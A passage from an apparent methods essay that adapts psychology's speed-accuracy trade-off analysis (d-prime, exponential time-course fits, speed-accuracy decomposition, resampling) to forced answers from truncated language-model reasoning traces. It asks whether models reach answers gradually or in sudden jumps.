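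Jiang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode, so the responses were mostly ordinary step-by-step answers, and only 3.4% reached the limit. About 40% of Zhou and colleagues' reasoning traces reached the same limit. CRATER's predictions may therefore be less accurate for long reasoning traces.

### Traces cut off by the limit

Each way of drawing the curve treats these traces differently:

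| Measure | What happens to a trace that reaches the limit | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor accuracy and its decomposition | It stays among the survivors, with a forced answer | The forced answer reflects what the reasoning had reached |
| Accuracy over all traces | It counts with its forced answer | The system would return that answer at the limit |
| Correct completion by the limit | It counts as a failure | A late answer has no value |
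| Accuracy among finished traces | It drops out | Unfinished traces would have been as accurate as finished ones, if the figure is to describe them all |
| CRATER | It counts as unfinished and censored | Nothing about how it would have ended |

The three outcomes set bounds on the accuracy the model would reach without a limit, though none of these measures gives that accuracy itself. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy would have been 88.2% if all its unfinished responses had eventually been wrong, and 97.9% if all had been right. Carlon and colleagues' procedure for missing traces likewise scores them all as correct and then all as wrong. A higher limit narrows the range because fewer traces reach it. For Zhou and colleagues, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens cut the share of traces that reached it from 44% to 11%.

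Readers can check for survivor bias themselves if researchers state the generation limit and publish the following at every cut point:

- The total number of traces, and how many had finished correctly, finished wrongly or not finished.
- Forced-answer accuracy among the unfinished traces, with its uncertainty.
- Accuracy over all traces, using the model's own answer wherever a trace had finished.
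- The accuracy at the previous cut of the traces that are still unfinished at this one, which is the R in the decomposition.
- The number of missing traces, and the range of results they allow.

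## Scoring the answers and fitting a time course

Keeping every trace on the curve makes accuracy comparable across cuts, but the percentage of right answers can still mislead. A score of 40% is below chance with two options and well above chance with ten. A model can also score well without checking anything. If 90% of the steps in a set of proofs are valid, a model that always answers "valid" scores 90%.

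### Separating knowledge from a favourite answer

For yes-or-no questions, psychologists score the two kinds of item separately. Suppose a model has to judge whether proof steps are valid. Its hit rate is the share of valid steps it calls valid, and its false-alarm rate is the share of invalid steps it calls valid. The measure d-prime is the distance between the two:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

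The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 15.9% becomes −1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Here are invented results from two cuts, with equal numbers of valid and invalid steps:

| Cut | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97.7% | 50% | 74% | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Late | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84% | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

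Accuracy rises by ten points, but the model is no better at telling valid steps from invalid ones. It has only stopped favouring "valid".

A d-prime of 0 means chance performance, and scores near 4 are treated as almost perfect in *Speed-accuracy trade-off modelling and its interface with experimental syntax* (Foraker, Cunnings and Martin, 2023). The usual formula assumes that the evidence behind the answers follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of item. Perfect rates need an adjustment because z(100%) is infinite. A common adjustment counts 50 hits out of 50 as 49.5, so the highest possible d-prime depends on the number of questions.

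Anyone copying the formula should check that it uses the inverse of the normal distribution function. Logačev and Bozkurt (2021), in *Statistical Power in Response Signal Paradigm Experiments*, print the function itself, which would give 0.24 instead of 2 for the late cut.

### Questions with several options

The simplest adjustment for guessing rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

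corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Before writing any reasoning, Qwen3-14B gets 37.4% on GPQA Diamond, where chance is 25%, and 50.4% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 16.5% and 44.9%, which widens the gap between the two test sets from 13 points to 28.

This correction assumes that the model either can answer a question without guessing or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so the corrected score isn't exactly the share of questions it can answer without guessing. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of a preference for one letter. If an interrupted model always picks A, and A is right on 30% of the questions, the model will score 30%. Shuffling the options so that each letter is right equally often solves this.

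D-prime extends to several options if each option produces a noisy amount of evidence and the respondent picks the one with the most. Robinson (2023) compares this account of human choice with the softmax function, which language models also use to turn their scores for possible next tokens into probabilities.

A researcher who can read those probabilities doesn't need to reduce them to right or wrong. If p is the probability of the correct option, its log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). They are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so they keep rising after the model's choice has stopped changing. Psychologists apply the same transformation to accuracy. Heitz shows that it straightens the curves from the letter-string experiment on working memory, so that the two groups differ in slope.

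Proper scores measure the quality of the probabilities a model assigns. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all the options, counting the correct one as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better for both, but they differ in how much they penalize confident mistakes. If a model puts nearly all the probability on one wrong option out of four, lowering the correct option's share from 1% to 0.01% doubles the log loss, from 4.6 to 9.2. The Brier score rises only from 1.92 to about 2, its maximum.

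This difference affected Carlon and colleagues' comparison of reasoning effort in the gpt-oss models. They compared finished low- and medium-effort traces with high-effort traces cut to the same length. The finished traces were more accurate. They also had better Brier scores in seven of eight comparisons, but worse log loss in all eight. Between 20.9% and 36.0% of the finished traces left the correct option with a probability below 0.01%, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the cut ones. A finished trace usually contains a stated answer, so the probabilities may mostly reflect how reliably the model repeats that answer. Log loss is therefore more informative among unfinished traces, and accuracy should appear beside it.

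### The standard curve

To summarise how scores grow with time, psychologists usually fit an exponential approach to a limit. At processing time t:

d-prime(t) = asymptote × (1 − exp(−rate × (t − onset))) when t is later than the onset, and 0 before it

The curve closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the asymptote in each unit of time. The time constant, which is the reciprocal of the rate, is how long the curve takes after the onset to cover 63% of the distance from the starting level to the asymptote. It covers 86% after two time constants and 95% after three. The formula describes the curve's shape without explaining it, whereas accumulation models derive a curve from an assumed decision process.

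Foraker and colleagues relate each parameter to when individual decisions finish. A lower asymptote means fewer decisions ever succeed. The onset reflects the fastest decisions, and the rate reflects how spread out the finishing times are. An extra step on every trial would therefore delay the onset, while an extra step on only some trials, such as rereading a sentence after misunderstanding it, would lower the rate.

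### One experiment with two good fits

Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, used the curve to study how people find a sentence's subject when they reach its verb. Five Yale undergraduates listened to 384 sentences and judged whether each was acceptable. The shortest sentences had nothing between subject and verb, such as "The book ripped" (acceptable) and "The book laughed" (unacceptable). Others had four words in between ("The book that the editor admired ripped") or eight ("The book that the editor who quit the journal admired ripped").

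Fifteen tones sounded 350 ms apart, starting just before the last word, and participants responded at each tone. They pressed both the "yes" and "no" keys until they had an opinion, then pressed only one, and could switch at any time. If they searched back through the sentence word by word, they should have been slower with eight intervening words than with four.

The final d-prime was 3.58 with no intervening words, 2.55 with four and 1.45 with eight, so distance clearly lowered the asymptote. To find out whether it also affected speed, Johns and colleagues compared nested fits. They began with one curve for all the sentences and added parameters one at a time. Their measure was adjusted R², the share of variation in the scores that the curves account for, with a penalty for each extra parameter:

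| Parameters | Adjusted R², average data |
|---|---|
| 1 asymptote, 1 rate, 1 onset | 0.585 |
| 3 asymptotes, 1 rate, 1 onset | 0.980 |
| 3 asymptotes, 1 rate, 2 onsets | 0.992 |
| 3 asymptotes, 1 rate, 3 onsets | 0.992 |
| 3 asymptotes, 2 rates, 1 onset | 0.996 |

A second onset or rate, shared by all the sentences with intervening words, improved the fit. A third onset didn't improve any participant's fit, and a third rate didn't help either. Johns and colleagues concluded that people were slower when they had to retrieve the subject from memory, but no slower with eight intervening words than with four, which is evidence against a word-by-word search.

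The data were much less clear about whether retrieval delays the onset or lowers the rate. In the fit with two onsets, improvement began at 0.83 seconds for the short sentences and 1.22 for the others. In the fit with two rates, it began at 0.89 seconds for all of them, but the rate fell from 1.16 to 0.44 per second. The nested comparison can't choose between these, because neither is a simpler version of the other. They predict nearly the same scores for most of the trial, as the figures for sentences with four intervening words show:

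| Processing time | d-prime, later onset | d-prime, slower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 seconds | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| 3 seconds | 2.07 | 1.97 |
| 4.7 seconds | 2.54 | 2.65 |

Only the earliest responses clearly distinguish the two fits. The estimated asymptote also changes, from 2.69 with a later onset to 3.26 with a slower rate, because the slower curve is still rising when the tones end. Johns and colleagues preferred the later onset because fitting two rates gave unrealistically high asymptotes for two of the five participants. In a second experiment with 22 young people of widely varying reading skill, both fits scored 0.995.

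Some researchers avoid the choice by adding the onset to the time constant. That doesn't help here because the two curves have different asymptotes, which makes the sum 2.4 seconds for one fit and 3.2 seconds for the other.

### How much a missing difference means

The argument against a word-by-word search depends on not finding a third speed, so it matters whether the experiment could have detected one. Logačev and Bozkurt simulated experiments in which the true difference was known, with 10 to 50 participants and 20 to 80 responses per condition at each of 17 delays. With one response per trial, most designs detected a difference of more than 0.6 in the asymptote at least 80% of the time. They often detected differences in onset less than half the time, and differences in rate even less often.

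Designs with several responses per trial, like that of Johns and colleagues, did worse on every parameter. A difference of 150 ms in the time constant, which is large for language research, went undetected more than half the time. Logačev and Bozkurt report that Pankratz, Yadav and colleagues (2021) also found low power in *Statistical properties of the speed-accuracy trade-off (SAT) paradigm in sentence processing*, which worked from the data of a published experiment.

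The order of the comparisons also affects the result. If researchers settle the number of asymptotes and onsets first, a difference in rate can be mistaken for a difference in asymptote or onset. In the simulations, starting from the fullest fit and removing parameters was better at detecting differences in rate. Researchers should fix the order before seeing the data and report both the fullest fit and the one they prefer.

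### Fitting a model that starts above chance

Human curves start at zero because the participant has barely seen the stimulus. A language model has processed the whole question before it writes its first token of reasoning, so its curve should start from the no-reasoning baseline. With that baseline as a floor and the accuracy of complete traces as a ceiling, the curve after the onset becomes:

accuracy(t) = floor + (ceiling − floor) × (1 − exp(−(t − onset) / time constant))

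Carlon and colleagues published the figures needed to try this on Qwen3-14B, using 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning and 76.8% for full traces, a gap of 26.4 points. If the onset is zero, each cut gives its own estimate of the time constant. At 512 tokens, accuracy was 60.0%, which leaves 16.8 of the 26.4 points still to gain. The natural logarithm of 26.4 / 16.8 is 0.452, and 512 / 0.452 is about 1,130 tokens. The same calculation at the later cuts gives:

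| Cut | Accuracy | Share of the gap remaining | Implied time constant | Traces finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 60.0% | 63.6% | 1,130 tokens | 19.4% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% | 22.7% | 1,380 tokens | 69.0% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% | 0.8% | 1,680 tokens | 94.2% |

If accuracy followed a single exponential, the time constant would be the same at every cut. The best single value, about 1,275 tokens, predicts accuracies of 59.1%, 71.5% and 76.8%. These predictions are too low at the first cut and too high at the other two, so accuracy rises faster at the start and more slowly later than one exponential allows. Letting the onset vary shows the same problem, because fitting the first two cuts then puts the onset at about −160 tokens, before the reasoning begins.

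The estimate from 8,192 tokens deserves little weight. Accuracy there was 0.2 points below the ceiling, which is one question out of 500. Raising the ceiling by one point would change the time constant from 1,680 to about 2,620 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, accuracy was 76.4%, two questions below the original ceiling, and the same calculation with that ceiling gives a time constant of 3,910 tokens. Cuts where the curve is still well below its ceiling are much more useful for estimating speed.

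Mixed difficulty is one possible reason for the rising values. If half of the eventual gain came from easier questions with a time constant of 700 tokens, and half from harder ones with a time constant of 2,000, a single exponential fitted to the average would give 1,100, 1,300 and 1,710 tokens at the three cuts, close to the real values. The estimates rise because the easier questions supply most of the early gain, so the harder ones dominate the end of the curve. Any mixture of different time constants produces a similar rise.

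But there is little evidence that the difference between the time constants of 1,130 and 1,380 tokens is real, and it may be chance variation between traces. In their experiment with eight traces per question, Carlon and colleagues got 59.7% at 512 tokens and 72.1% at 2,048 with the ordinary prompt, on the same 500 questions. With the earlier floor and ceiling, those figures imply time constants of 1,180 and 1,190 tokens, which are nearly equal, as a single exponential predicts.

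The time constant partly reflects how soon traces finish, so it shouldn't be read as the speed at which unfinished reasoning improves. Accuracy among the unfinished traces hardly changed across the three cuts (52.4%, 50.3% and 51.7%), although survivor bias may hide some improvement.

These time constants also depend on how answers are scored. Converting accuracy to log-odds would change them because it stretches the top of the scale more than the middle, although correcting for chance doesn't, since it rescales the whole curve uniformly. So a rate fitted to d-prime in people can't be compared directly with one fitted to accuracy in a model, even after converting seconds to tokens.

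This curve can only rise, so it doesn't fit some data. On Dalton's addition problems, for example, forced answers were far less accurate partway through the trace than before any reasoning.

### Repeated cuts are not independent evidence

Forcing answers at 50 cuts in each of 500 traces produces 25,000 answers, but from only 500 questions. If a trace is wrong at 1,000 tokens, it will probably be wrong at 1,050, so a fitting program that treats every answer as independent will make the estimates look far too certain. The same kind of correlation, between responses within a trial, lowered the power of Logačev and Bozkurt's simulated experiments.

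Resampling by question deals with this. The researcher draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps every cut of each question drawn. They fit the curve to this new set, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. Carlon and colleagues did this with 10,000 resamples to get intervals for accuracy. For a time constant, the researcher should recalculate the floor and ceiling in every resample, because both are also measured. If accuracy at a late cut often reaches or passes the ceiling, that cut can't give a usable time constant.

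If there are several traces per question, the researcher can draw questions first and then traces within each question. The resulting interval applies to new questions of the same kind, but not to other models.

Dependence between cuts can also make a change clearer than separate intervals suggest. For Qwen3-14B, the 95% intervals overlap, with 66.8–74.8% at 2,048 tokens and 72.8–80.2% at 8,192 tokens. But 345 of the 500 traces had already finished by the earlier cut, so their answers couldn't change. Among the other 155, the number of right answers rose by 29. Even if all 155 had switched between right and wrong, a net gain that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

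A researcher who checks each cut along a curve to find the first that differs from the floor has several chances of getting a false positive. Simultaneous bands allow for this by widening the intervals so that they contain the whole true curve in 95% of repetitions. When Carlon and colleagues tested the prompt that announced a token limit, its 2.0-point gain on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens had an ordinary interval of 0.4 to 3.7 and a simultaneous band of 0.1 to 3.9.

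With few cuts, it may be better not to fit a curve. A curve with three free parameters can often match three points exactly, so the fit can't show whether its shape is right. Carlon and colleagues instead averaged the difference between the two prompts from 512 to 16,384 tokens, giving each doubling equal weight, which required no assumption about the curve's shape. On MMLU-Pro, the average difference was 0.4 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.5).

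Larger datasets allow a hierarchical fit, which estimates the individual curves and the spread between them together. Psychologists have usually fitted each participant separately, so a participant's noisy responses can produce an implausible asymptote. A hierarchical fit pulls such estimates towards the group, and Logačev and Bozkurt hope it will improve statistical power.

For a language model, researchers can give each question its own floor, ceiling and time constant, as they would each participant in a human study. This accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, but it requires several traces per question, because one series of right and wrong answers isn't enough to estimate three parameters. Researchers also have to assume how the time constants are distributed across questions, and should check whether a different assumption changes the result.

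### What an average onset can't say about one trace

The onset of an average accuracy curve reflects the earliest traces rather than a typical one. Suppose 10 out of 100 traces reach the right answer after 200 tokens and the other 90 after 2,000. Average accuracy starts to rise at 200 tokens, 1,800 tokens before most traces reach the right answer.

The estimate also depends on the size of the experiment. If only one trace in a hundred had the answer at 200 tokens, a small sample would probably miss the rise, and the estimated onset would be later. The average curve can also be smooth even if each trace improved in sudden steps, because the steps can happen at different moments. An onset of 200 tokens therefore doesn't show that a particular trace had reached its answer by then.

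## Telling gradual progress from a sudden step

A smooth speed-accuracy curve can come from traces that improve gradually or from traces that each reach the answer in a single step. The difference matters when looking for the moment a model decided, because a trace that improves gradually has no such moment.

### Why the average can't settle it

Suppose a model guesses blindly on four-option questions until one token of reasoning gives it the answer, and is always right after that. Every token has the same small chance, h, of being the one. The share of traces still guessing after t tokens is then 1 − h multiplied by itself t times, which is an exponential decay:

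share still guessing = (1 − h)ᵗ = exp(−t / time constant)

The time constant is −1 / ln(1 − h), or very nearly 1/h when h is small. Traces that are still guessing score 25% and the rest score 100%, so average accuracy is:

accuracy(t) = 25% + 75% × (1 − exp(−t / time constant))

This is exactly the standard curve that psychologists fit, with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and an onset of zero. But no single trace follows it. If h is one in a thousand, 63.2% of traces have jumped after 1,000 tokens, and average accuracy is 72.4%. A gradual process that gave every trace a 72.4% chance of being right at that point would produce the same average.

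A curve with some other shape is no more informative, because jumps can produce any curve that rises from floor to ceiling. They do so when the share of traces that have jumped by each moment follows that curve.

A person gives one answer per trial, so the raw data look the same for a sudden step and for gradual progress, with 72.4% of answers correct in both cases. A model's answer probabilities can distinguish the two. With a sudden step, the correct option has a probability of 25% in some traces and 100% in the others, whereas with gradual progress it has a probability of 72.4% in every trace.

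### Fast guesses

A mixture of blind guesses and informed answers can also look like partial information on every trial. Ratcliff and Kang (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people judged the tilt of a striped patch under five levels of time pressure. Under the strongest pressure, accuracy was 56.6%, as if people had picked up a little information on each trial.

The response times, however, suggested that many answers were guesses. Answers faster than 300 ms were 51.7% correct, which could be chance, and some participants' times formed two separate clusters, one on each side of 300 ms. All but one participant had responses as fast as 31 ms, too soon to be a reaction to the patch. Ratcliff and Kang fitted a mixture of random guesses and real decisions, and estimated that about 74% of trials were fast guesses under the strongest pressure, 20% under the next strongest, and none under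 the other three. Under the strongest pressure, most of the accuracy above chance therefore came from the quarter of trials on which people had made a decision.

With a model, the researcher has to look for such a mixture in the answer probabilities, because the researcher sets the time of the forced answer and so has no response times to analyze.

### Separating finished decisions from guesses

Even without fast guesses, interrupted trials mix two kinds of answer. On some trials people have finished deciding when the signal comes, and on others they have to guess from what they know so far. *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action* (Meyer, Irwin and colleagues, 1988) introduced speed-accuracy decomposition to estimate how accurate those guesses are. If decisions are all-or-none, people who haven't finished know nothing about the answer, so their guesses should be at chance.

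The technique uses the titration procedure, which mixes ordinary trials with signalled ones. On signalled trials, the person must give a best guess when a tone sounds, which may be before they are ready.

The analysis treats each signalled trial as a race between the ordinary decision, which starts with the stimulus, and a guess, which starts with the tone. Whichever finishes first produces the answer. The crucial assumption is that the two are independent, so the tone doesn't speed up or slow down the ordinary decision.

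Researchers first work out how long the guesses take. A signalled trial is still unanswered at a given moment only if both the decision and the guess are unfinished. If the two are independent, their chances multiply:

share of signalled trials unanswered = share of decisions unfinished × share of guesses unfinished

The ordinary trials give the share of decisions still unfinished at any moment. If 80% of ordinary trials and 20% of signalled trials are unanswered at 600 ms, then 20/80, or 25%, of guesses are unfinished at that moment. Repeating this for other moments gives the distribution of guessing times, which the researcher can use to calculate how often the ordinary decision finishes before the guess.

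The second step recovers the accuracy of the guesses by subtraction. Suppose the ordinary decision wins on 40% of signalled trials, those answers are 95% correct, and accuracy over all signalled trials is 71%:

1. Finished decisions contribute 0.40 × 95% = 38 percentage points.
2. The guesses must supply the other 71 − 38 = 33 points.
3. Guesses make up 60% of trials, so their accuracy is 33 / 0.60 = 55%.

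With two possible answers, that is five points above chance, a sign of slight partial information.

The subtraction magnifies errors. If measured accuracy were 73% instead of 71%, the estimate for guesses would rise from 55% to 58%. If 80% of decisions had finished instead of 40%, the same two-point error would move the estimate by ten points. *Semantic memory and the granularity of semantic relations* (Kounios, Montgomery and Smith, 1994) used late signals in one experiment and obtained an impossible estimated guessing accuracy of 102%.

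### Words, sentences and anagrams

Meyer and colleagues describe two experiments on recognising words. In one, people judged whether a single string of letters was a word, like MAID, or not, like BROP. The tone came 100 to 275 ms after the string, on average. The accuracy of the guesses rose steadily with the delay, without a plateau, to nearly 85%, compared with about 95% on ordinary trials.

In the other, people saw two strings and judged whether they were the same kind (both words or both nonwords). The accuracy of guesses stayed near chance, at about 53%, until just before the fastest ordinary decisions finished. It then levelled off at about 68%, far below the 93% on ordinary trials. Meyer and colleagues took the first result as evidence of gradual progress and the second as evidence of a process with at least one intermediate step.

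Neither inference is secure, because guess accuracy is also an average over all the trials on which the decision was unfinished. The steady rise is evidence against a single jump to a finished answer, but a process with one intermediate step could produce it if people reached that step at different times and could guess from it with at least 85% accuracy. Conversely, Ratcliff showed in 1988 that a continuous process with randomly drifting evidence can produce an apparent plateau, although Meyer and colleagues say other features of their data may count against that explanation.

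Kounios and colleagues found evidence of partial information that barely depended on the subtraction. Eight trained participants judged sentences such as "Many people own cars" and "Many people own comets". On signalled trials, a row of symbols covered the sentence 100 or 280 ms after the last word appeared. Participants responded to the early signal at about 410 ms, while even the fastest ordinary responses took 493 ms on average, so nearly all answers to the early signal were guesses. Their d-prime was 0.57, where 0 is chance. For guesses after the later signal, the estimated d-prime was 1.32, compared with 3.11 on ordinary trials. This shows that people had some information before they finished judging the sentence, but two delays are too few to tell a gradual rise from a few steps.

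Experiments with anagrams gave a different result. Participants decided whether a string of letters could be rearranged into a word, as RTAIN can be into TRAIN. Kounios and Smith (1995), in *Speed-accuracy decomposition yields a sudden insight into all-or-none information processing*, chose this task because solutions seem to come suddenly, and found little or no partial information in two experiments. Smith and Kounios (1996), in *Sudden Insight*, also report two anagram experiments with that result, and note that every earlier study using speed-accuracy decomposition had found partial information.

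This makes sense for anagrams, since trying a wrong arrangement gives little information about whether another will work. A finding about one kind of problem may therefore not hold for another. A result of "little or no" partial information also doesn't rule out a small amount, especially when the estimate comes from a subtraction that magnifies noise.

### De Jong's objection

In 1991 De Jong questioned the assumption that the tone does not affect the ordinary decision. A sudden sound can speed up people's responses to something they see. If the tone did this, more decisions would finish on signalled trials than the ordinary trials suggest, and the subtraction would count the correct answers from those extra decisions as correct guesses.

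Even a small effect of the tone would be enough to make blind guesses look partly informed. In the worked example, the estimate from ordinary trials was that 40% of decisions had finished. If the tone raised that to about 47% and every guess was blind, total accuracy would be 0.47 × 95% + 0.53 × 50%, which is again 71%. The apparent guessing accuracy of 55% would then reflect no partial information.

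In a brief note, Kounios and colleagues said they had used a visual signal instead of a tone to rule out this effect. They also argued that De Jong's account could hardly explain the anagram results, since a tone that created false partial information should have done so with anagrams too. They left the full reply to a manuscript that Meyer and Irwin were preparing.

The first point holds for their own experiment, where the signal would have had to speed up even the fastest decisions by about 80 ms to explain a typical early guess, but not for the word experiments, which used tones. The anagram argument is weaker, because De Jong's effect would have been small anyway if the signals in the anagram experiments were also visual or came when few people were close to a solution.

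Smith, Kounios and Osterhout (1997) tested the technique more generally in *The Robustness and Applicability of Speed-Accuracy Decomposition*. They generated artificial data with known amounts of partial information and compared the technique's estimates with those amounts. It worked reasonably well under some violations of its assumptions. They advised researchers to accompany every study with a simulation based on that study's observed values.

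### What changes with a model

A researcher studying a model doesn't need to infer a race, because the saved traces show which runs had finished before the cut. De Jong's problem also largely disappears, because cutting a copy of a trace can't speed up the original. The closest equivalent occurs when a model keeps reasoning after the inserted end marker.

However, a model may write its answer well before the trace ends and use the next thousand tokens to check it. If half the unfinished traces on a four-option test already contain the correct answer and the model guesses blindly on the rest, forced answers will be 62.5% correct even though no trace has partial information. Removing the finished traces therefore isn't enough, and the researcher has to compare each trace's forced answers from one cut to the next.

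Scalena and colleagues (June 2026) did this and concluded that most traces reach their answer abruptly, often in a single sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They sampled 16 traces per question from gpt-oss-20b and eight from each of the others, and made the model answer before the first sentence and after every sentence.

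At each cut, they measured the model's confidence from the first token of the forced answer. For each trace, they set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence before reasoning and at the end. If confidence was below the threshold, they counted the cut as no guess. If it was above, they counted the forced answer as a final guess when it matched the final answer and as a mid-guess otherwise. Their conclusions did not change when they moved the threshold to between 30% and 70% of the way from the starting confidence to the final confidence.

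For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, confidence clustered near the starting and final levels, with little in between. The largest rise in a trace was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9, over 3,119 traces). This largest rise marks the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, the boundary came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test set, but for Gemma it came only 13–23% of the way through. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the halfway threshold in every trace.

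The number-changing test was meant to confirm that the boundary separates reasoning that affects the answer from reasoning that doesn't. When half the numbers were altered instead of a fifth, the share of answers that stayed the same fell from 61% to 27% for changes before the boundary and from 95% to 72% for changes after it. Altering half the later numbers therefore changed 28% of the answers, even though the model could still read everything up to the boundary intact. This is hard to reconcile with Scalena and colleagues' description of the later reasoning as having little or no effect on the answer.

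The test also provides little evidence that the change is sudden. Even if a trace improves gradually, damaging the text before a late cut should do more harm than damaging the text after it. To show that the boundary is special, the researchers would have to repeat the test at other sentences, say ten before it and ten after.

### Several steps, or one?

Many traces had more than one confident answer. Scalena and colleagues sorted 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500 by their guesses, and 41% contained at least one confident mid-guess, as did 65% of 626 traces on GPQA Diamond. Traces with more mid-guesses were longer. On MATH-500, the median length was 428 tokens for traces with none, 609 for those with one and 904 for those with two or more. In traces with mid-guesses, the model moved from one answer to another, so "from ignorance to knowledge in a single step" is a poor description even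 if each change was abrupt.

These traces also show that Scalena and colleagues' measure of confidence is ambiguous. The main text uses the highest probability on any first token, whereas an appendix uses the probability of the token that begins the final answer. If a model switches from 90% sure of 12 to 90% sure of its final answer, 75, the first measure stays the same but the second rises sharply. The boundary could therefore fall at the first confident guess under the main text's definition and at the switch under the appendix's.

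### Does a ratio of 4.6 mean a jump?

Every trace has a largest rise, so finding a boundary in each one doesn't show that the change was sudden. *Oops, Wait* (2026) has the same problem. It locates a "probability jump" by comparing the average answer probability over four steps with the average over the next four, and picking the point where the difference is greatest. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to a single outlier, but the method will still identify a jump when the probability rises steadily.

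A better rule allows for a trace with no sudden step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls a climb sudden only if one step accounts for at least half of it, and gradual otherwise. It measures the expected outcome instead of availability. It samples 50 free continuations from each step and counts the step as high if at least 32 reach the reference answer.

Scalena and colleagues infer suddenness from the clustering and the ratio, but two of their choices could influence both. First, they dropped traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 50 percentage points. This was reasonable for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but it left only traces with a large climb. Second, they measured the climb in probability, which changes quickly around 50% and slowly near 0% and 100%.

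Probabilities can make gradual progress look like a sudden step, a distortion that log-odds remove. Suppose a trace's log-odds rise by exactly 1 per sentence, from −10 to +10. The probability is still below 5% or above 95% at 16 of the 21 cuts. Probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 are therefore weak evidence of a jump.

The ratio of the largest rise in probability to the second largest is better evidence against steady progress. In this example, it is between 1 and 1.26, depending on where the cuts fall. Bigger steps can give a bigger ratio, up to 6.5 if log-odds rise by 4 per sentence, but the model would then go from 2% to 98% in about two sentences. Slow, steady progress therefore can't explain a typical ratio of 4.6.

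An uneven climb can. In this invented trace, log-odds rise five times by similar amounts, with small falls in between:

| Cut | Change in log-odds | Log-odds | Probability of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −7 | 0.1% |
| 1 | +3 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −1 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | +3 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 4 | +4 | +2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 81.8% |
| 6 | +2.5 | +4 | 98.2% |
| 7 | −0.5 | +3.5 | 97.1% |
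| 8 | +3 | +6.5 | 99.8% |

The largest rise in log-odds is only a third bigger than the next largest. In probability, however, cut 4 adds 76.2 points, 4.6 times the next largest rise of 16.4 points at cut 6. The trace would pass both filters because every probability is below 12% or above 81%, and confidence never falls back below halfway after the boundary. It would also count as a sudden climb under the rule that one step must supply half the total rise.

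One invented trace shows only that uneven progress can give a ratio of 4.6. Whether that ratio is typical depends on how much log-odds vary from sentence to sentence in real traces, and a simulation can account for that variation.

### A simulation to separate the cases

The simulation should compare the jump with a noisy walk, in which log-odds tend to rise but by a random amount each time. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) uses a simpler comparison to test whether people's thoughts move in jumps. It pairs each observed path with a smoothed copy that follows the same route in equal steps, then checks whether the largest 5% of real steps exceed those of the copies by more than chance, as estimated from 500 random reshufflings. Equal steps are too weak a comparison here, because any uneven path has some steps that are larger than average, even without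 a jump.

A researcher with Scalena and colleagues' data could proceed as follows:

1. Convert the probability of the final answer to log-odds at every cut, for all traces, including those the filters removed. Cap extreme values, since the difference between 99.999% and 99.9999% may be only numerical error.
2. Measure the number of sentences, the starting log-odds, and the average and spread of the changes between cuts. Check whether rises tend to be followed by falls, which would suggest noisy readings. A real jump would inflate the spread, so repeat the measurement without the largest change in each trace.
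3. Generate thousands of artificial traces of four kinds: a steady rise, a noisy walk, a single jump between two flat stretches, and several jumps. Match the lengths and starting points to the real ones, and add the same reading noise to all four.
4. Convert the artificial traces back to probabilities and apply the original filters and boundary rule. Record the ratio in probability and in log-odds, the clustering, and the lowest confidence after the boundary.
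5. Compare these with the real values, resampling by question, because the 3,119 traces come from at most 500 questions.
6. Test the method on new artificial traces of known kinds, and report how often it identifies them correctly.

If simulated noisy walks regularly give a median ratio near 4.6, the published ratio can't distinguish them from jumps. If their median ratio rarely exceeds 2, the case for jumps becomes much stronger. Scalena and colleagues give the ratio only for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, so running the simulation separately for each model and test set would also show whether the result extends beyond that combination.

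Closer cuts provide a second test, using real traces. If the researcher halves the distance between cuts, the three simplest kinds of progress should behave differently:

| Kind of progress | Largest to second-largest rise in log-odds | Size of a typical large rise when cuts are twice as close |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | About 1 | Halves |
| Noisy walk | Usually somewhat above 1 | Falls by roughly 30% |
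| Single jump | Well above 1 | Stays the same |

The figure for the noisy walk assumes successive changes are independent, so that their spread shrinks with the square root of the distance between cuts. Noise in the readings doesn't shrink as the cuts get closer, so the researcher has to estimate it first, for example by forcing answers with slightly different prompts at the same cut.

### A jump in what?

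Even a real jump in the answer's probability may mark when the model writes the answer down rather than when it works it out. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a MATH-500 problem on which Qwen2.5-14B's probability for the answer went from 0.00 at the second step to 1.00 at the third. The paper reads this probability from the model's internal layers instead of from forced answers. The third step was the sentence "Therefore, the minimum value is 16," but the reasoning that led to 16 was in the second step. The paper acknowledges that its measure may be detecting commitment to the answer's token rather than knowledge of the solution.

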